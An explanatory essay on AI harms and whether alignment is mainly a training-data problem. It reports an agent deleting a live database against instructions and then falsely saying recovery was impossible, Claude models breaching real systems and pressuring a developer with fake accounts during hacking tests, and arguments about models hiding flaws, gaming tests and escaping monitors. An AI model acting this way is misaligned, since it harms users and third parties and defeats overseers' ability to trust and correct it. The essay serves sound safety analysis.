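Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions and covered 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

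A third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

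Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* for NPR, the American public radio network. Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic said some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website.

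If Anthropic is right, the test overstated the risk to people who use Claude's own website, but voters who reach Claude through another company's app could still lack the safeguards. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards made little difference to accuracy. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, and publishing every answer, would settle most of the disagreement.

Better training data would be of limited help. A model that finished training in the spring can't have learned the new deadline if officials changed it in September, however accurate its data were. It has to look the deadline up, so its answer depends on the pages it finds, just as a filtered model's answers about biology depend on the passage someone gives it.

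The web pages that chatbots draw on are often unreliable. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides, covering every US county. The guides often repeated mistakes from websites that appeared to have been written with AI's help. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for trusted organisations to supply election information, but this did not prevent significant errors, such as ChatGPT listing a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist.

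A better design might fetch deadlines only from election offices and show the voter the official page. Access to a trusted source is not enough if the product can still answer from somewhere else. The product could also refuse to answer when it finds no official page, but refusals leave voters without the information they asked for. In Gardner's figures, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

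Gardner thinks that if AI systems can't get simple facts right, "they should not be in the business of providing them". This would change what the systems are permitted to do. It would prevent this harm completely, but it would also remove the correct answers, which were about 86% of the total. Whether voters would be better off depends on where they would look instead, which the test did not measure.

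### An agent that could delete a live database

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent can act without waiting for anyone.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin described the incident publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

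Better training, particularly on situations that involve tools, could have made the agent more likely to follow the instruction. Anthropic found that its own earlier safety training had lacked such situations. But even a rare mistake happens often when enough people use an agent. Suppose each customer's agent runs 1,000 database commands a day and wrongly deletes something important once in 100,000 commands. Each customer would lose something important about every 100 days. If training made the mistake ten times rarer, each customer would still have a loss about every 1,000 days, and a company with 1,000 customers would see about one a day.

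Taking away the agent's permission to delete live data would prevent all of these, whatever the agent had learned. Replit's main remedy likewise limited what the agent could change. It began separating the database the agent works on from the one customers use, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a program that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside it is, the surrounding system gives it no way to do anything else. But few people would pay for an agent that limited, and programmers sometimes need to delete live data. If the agent has to ask before every command, its user may soon approve requests without reading them. A better compromise is to let the agent work freely on a copy and require approval only for changes to the live database.

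Permissions are likely to matter more as people give agents access to their email, files and bank accounts. Rowe and colleagues found that complaints about privacy and security breaches involving agents were also growing. Some of these breaches may come from flaws in the models, but an agent can't leak files it doesn't have permission to open.

### Who decides what a model may do?

Replit and Lemkin both wanted to protect the database, so they only had to find the right restriction. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether there should be restrictions at all.

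Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

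The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm adds that in August a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

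Both sides have a serious case. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behaviour. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's managers. But a supplier may reasonably refuse to help with work it considers dangerous or wrong, and a government that punishes it for saying so could discourage other companies from objecting.

Better data could settle only a small part of this dispute. More accurate models would weaken an objection to autonomous weapons based on the models' mistakes, but not an objection to mass surveillance, because greater accuracy would let the government follow more people more closely. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse such work, but that would build the company's answer into the model, and the government objected to the company's power to do this.

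## Is alignment mainly a data problem?

However Anthropic had trained Claude, its argument with the Pentagon would have continued. Even so, some researchers hold that alignment is mainly a matter of training data. They can mean three different things:

- Text and demonstrations largely determine a model's character, meaning how it tends to behave across situations.
- All training signals together, including rewards and the environments in which a model practises, determine its character.
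- Getting these signals right would prevent most harm from AI.

Only the claim about text and demonstrations concerns data fixes, because changing a reward changes the target.

### What follows from "training determines character"

The claim about all training signals is nearly true by definition. A language model starts as a program full of random numbers, and training adjusts them. Call the starting numbers θ₀, the text and demonstrations *D*, the rewards *R*, the practice environments *E*, and the settings *S*, such as how long training lasts. The finished model is then

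θ = *T*(θ₀, *D*, *R*, *E*, *S*),

where *T* is the training procedure. A model has almost nowhere else to get a character from. The claim falls slightly short of a definition because θ₀ and *S* matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, could get an aligned or a misaligned model from the same insecure code, depending on when they stopped training.

If "data" includes every training signal, hardly any result could count against the claim that alignment is mainly a data problem. When ChatGPT began to flatter people, someone could say that its training signals were wrong, and when the flattery decreased, they could say that the signals had improved. Both statements are true, but neither would have helped OpenAI decide whether to rewrite its examples or drop the thumbs-up reward.

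It also doesn't follow that good training would prevent most harm. The formula describes how a model is made, but leaves out who uses it, what they want and which files it can open. Suppose AI causes 100 harms in a year. In 40, the model does something nobody intended, in 35 a user misleads it, and in 25 an organisation uses it to carry out a harmful policy. Perfect training would prevent the first 40. If the model also learned to refuse in 15 of the other 60, 45 harms would remain.

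If the numbers were different, training could prevent nearly all the harm. Many advocates of the data-centred view worry mainly about future systems escaping human control, and if most harm will come from that, they have good reason to concentrate on training. But that premise is a forecast, and it doesn't follow from the fact that training shapes a model.

Someone could defend the claim by counting training as "right" only if no harm follows. The claim would then also be true by definition, and just as little use to a developer.

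### The case for controlling the text

In 2024, Roger Dearnaley set out one of the most thorough data-centred proposals. Training on web text teaches a model to imitate people, including how they lie and seek power. Post-training makes this behaviour rarer but doesn't remove it, and Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour a model can still produce.

Dearnaley first considers a dataset in which everyone, human or machine, cares above all about the well-being of humanity. But a model trained on it would never have encountered a realistic human and might reject real people as impostors. Dearnaley therefore proposes a dataset that contains both humans who behave as badly as they really do and AIs who always act for the good of humanity. Markers in the text show which kind of character is speaking, even when an AI quotes a human. For example, if a bombing suspect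 starts to explain how to trigger a device, the AI narrator breaks off the quotation and summarises the rest. After training, developers would lock the model into the AI role.

The method trains the model only by next-token prediction, which has an advantage over rewards. An answer of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 predictions to learn from, whereas reward training may give it a single score for the whole answer, and the model might raise that score in ways nobody intended. The main drawback is that the method needs an enormous dataset, though AI could write most of it. Dearnaley presents the details as something to test rather than a finished design.

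Beren Millidge, also writing in 2024, emphasises how much control synthetic data could give developers over everything a model has read. They could leave out dangerous knowledge, show good values in many situations, and even describe a world slightly different from ours. For instance, the text might describe a security hole that engineers have in fact closed. A model that tried to escape might then try to exploit that hole, which developers would be monitoring.

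That trap works only while the model doesn't know that the hole no longer exists, and an agent with web access could look up the software and find out. Millidge also expected that nobody could trick such a model into revealing information it had never learned. As with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, this holds only until someone supplies the information.

Geodesic Research, which ran Tice and colleagues' experiments with academic and government partners, takes a more moderate position. It recommends that companies use pretraining for alignment, as they already do for abilities, and keep post-training. It argues that post-training safeguards are brittle, so a model should have good tendencies to fall back on when they fail.

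An early result seemed to show that good tendencies learned from documents could survive later training. The researchers trained their finished models further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and coding questions. The ordinary model went back to misbehaving as often as it had before post-training, while the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs stayed aligned. But the pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with roughly a hundred times as much data and a slightly different mix, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Without this result, the case for lasting good tendencies depends mainly on experiments in which the later training was fairly mild or encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

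Another objection is that stories about good AIs also fit an AI that is only pretending to be good. Dearnaley treats training as roughly updating on evidence. On that view, suppose a model starts with even odds between an honest AI character and one that betrays people at a random 1% of opportunities. After 300 stories in which an AI could betray someone and doesn't, the odds favour the honest character by about 20 to 1, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But suppose the second character instead betrays people only when it is certain that nobody is testing it. All 300 stories then fit it as well as they fit the honest character, so the odds stay even.

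Dearnaley proposes writing stories set long after testing has ended, in which an AI has gone centuries without seizing power, though it could have. These stories are evidence against a character that would eventually seize power, but weaker evidence against one that would wait even longer or act only in a situation no story describes.

### The case that rewards matter more

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, considers most current models fairly well aligned. But Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem. It distinguishes three ways training could go catastrophically wrong.

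| Possible cause | Estimated chance of catastrophe, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% |
| Rewards bring out a misaligned character that the model learned in pretraining | 10–15% |
| Rewards for long tasks create an agent with goals of its own | 20–25% |

Hubinger has since lowered the estimate for pretraining to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors even at very large scale. This partly supports Dearnaley, whose method uses only prediction. The numbers are one researcher's judgements, but they show where a critic of the data-centred view thinks the danger is.

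Companies want to sell agents that can do long tasks, such as running a business, but training models to do them raises a worry about their goals. Gaining money, gaining influence and staying in operation help with almost any long task, so a reward for profit also rewards these behaviours. With enough of this training, a model might stop acting out characters from its training data and become an agent that consistently pursues some goal. Whatever that goal was, the agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because developers would change it if it behaved badly. Its good behaviour would then earn the full reward, so training would no longer correct the goal.

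Each step is plausible, but as of late 2025 companies had done too little training of this kind to test the whole argument. Some optimists also reply that reward training selects only weakly for such goals, and that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to be benign.

Training could also reward different characters as models improve. A weak model that imitates a superintelligent AI does it badly and gets little reward, so training favours a character closer to the AIs of fiction, which might blackmail people openly. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligent AI well, and if the AI it imitates is misaligned, the model may also be much better at hiding the misalignment.

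Hubinger still wants better data. A model starts reward training without information about what earns reward, so training effectively searches through behaviours the model has already learned until one earns it. If the model's earlier training data included a lot about the character its developers want, and that character would earn high reward, training is more likely to settle on it. In one experiment Hubinger describes, researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model about an AI that tries to do whatever its scoring system rates highly. They then trained the model on some of that AI's habits, and it picked up the others too. Developers might use the same method to teach good qualities they can't easily check.

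Both sides agree that training text matters, but they disagree about what happens when rewards favor different behavior. Baines and colleagues' trading-crew experiment supports the critics, since a few contrary examples late in training outweighed a very large number of documents. But the experiment used a simple choice between two rules, and a broad character might be harder to override.

### When people can't judge the work

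Some researchers have become much more optimistic. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50% but lowered it to 5–8%.

Pretraining on human text gives models an understanding of human values that earlier game-playing systems lacked. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can release a model, see what goes wrong and correct the next one. Garriga-Alonso argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

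Fixing failures with better training data depends on people noticing them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once they are.

A made-up example shows how the same training could start to teach an agent to hide flaws. The agent finds a flaw in its work that it can't fix. If it admits the flaw, reviewers approve the work 30% of the time. If it hides the flaw, reviewers discover it with probability *c* and approve the work otherwise. Hiding the flaw therefore wins approval more often when 1 − *c* is greater than 0.3, that is, when reviewers discover fewer than 70% of hidden flaws.

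| Hidden flaws that reviewers discover | Approval for admitting | Approval for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% |

If the work becomes harder to judge and reviewers find only 40% of flaws, collecting ten times as many ratings would reward concealment more reliably. A company could instead give reviewers AI assistants or approve honest admissions of flaws more often. Greenblatt says basic methods of using AI to help oversee AI have worked better than expected. Both remedies correct the training target by changing what training rewards.

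### Good behaviour in tests

In 2026 several models seriously overstepped the limits of their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet.

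*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a critic of the company who pointed out that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents came from the misconfiguration rather than from misaligned goals, and had later walked this back. Either a correct configuration alone or a model that recognised the systems as real and stopped would have prevented the intrusions. The question of whether the problem was "mainly" configuration or training therefore has no useful answer, and a careful company would fix both.

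In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

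Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised someone was testing them. A test score alone can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, likewise warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

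Hubinger suggests two ways to learn more. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, since a model that gets better at acting aligned doesn't necessarily get better at hiding what it computes. They can also test the model on records of real work inside AI companies, which should be harder for it to distinguish from its ordinary use. More examples of good behaviour might improve the model's behaviour, but they would not answer the question by themselves.

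### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Only part of the argument concerns training. The report also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring and other restrictions would probably prevent much of the harm. It calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes produced severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. One stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

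METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence not included in the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

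The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review shows only that the available evidence could not establish how well the alignment training had worked, not that the training failed.

Limited ability keeps models safe only temporarily, because companies are trying to make them more capable. Training that was good enough for models that could do little damage may not be enough for their successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, looked at the separate danger that models could speed up AI research. With much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

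### What carries over from welfare, health and policing

A language model rewarded for user approval or profit can have much the same problem as the hospital software, which was trained on the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the software's problem because the hospital's records included patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Developers of a language model likewise need a measure of good behaviour that is independent of the reward, and for long, open-ended work they may not have one.

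Robodebt showed how officials can mislead the outsiders who check their work. Cotra does not accuse AI companies of anything similar, but finds their public safety claims too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence and, eventually, shared standards for every company.

Even if better training could prevent nearly every harm, accountability would still matter, because a company has to choose to do that training. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7%. Improving a dataset would not show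 whether Russell and Greenblatt are right about the politics.

The data-centred view is stronger for language models, because changing their training data can sometimes reduce harm that comes from an institution's policy. This is not true of a score that predicts who will reoffend. Robodebt's formula only produced a number, but a language model asked to write the debt letters could point out the flaw in averaging and decline. Developers could teach it to do this with examples of officials asking for help with unfair calculations.

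The department could get around this protection by using a different model, or by supplying only the final debt and asking for a polite letter. A model that refused whenever it disagreed with a policy would cause trouble, since it would sometimes be wrong and voters could not remove it. A sensible compromise might be for the model to raise its concern with someone who has the power to stop the letters, but this would work only if such a person existed and was willing to listen.

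The difficulty of checking a capable model's work counts against the data-centred view. A biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancer, and a hospital knows by the end of the following year what its patients cost. But if a capable model advises on how to run a company for ten years, nobody may know for a long time whether the advice was good, and a model that hides its mistakes could delay the answer further. Some advanced work is easier to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof that few people could follow, but developers can't write such a check for most of what they want from a good character.
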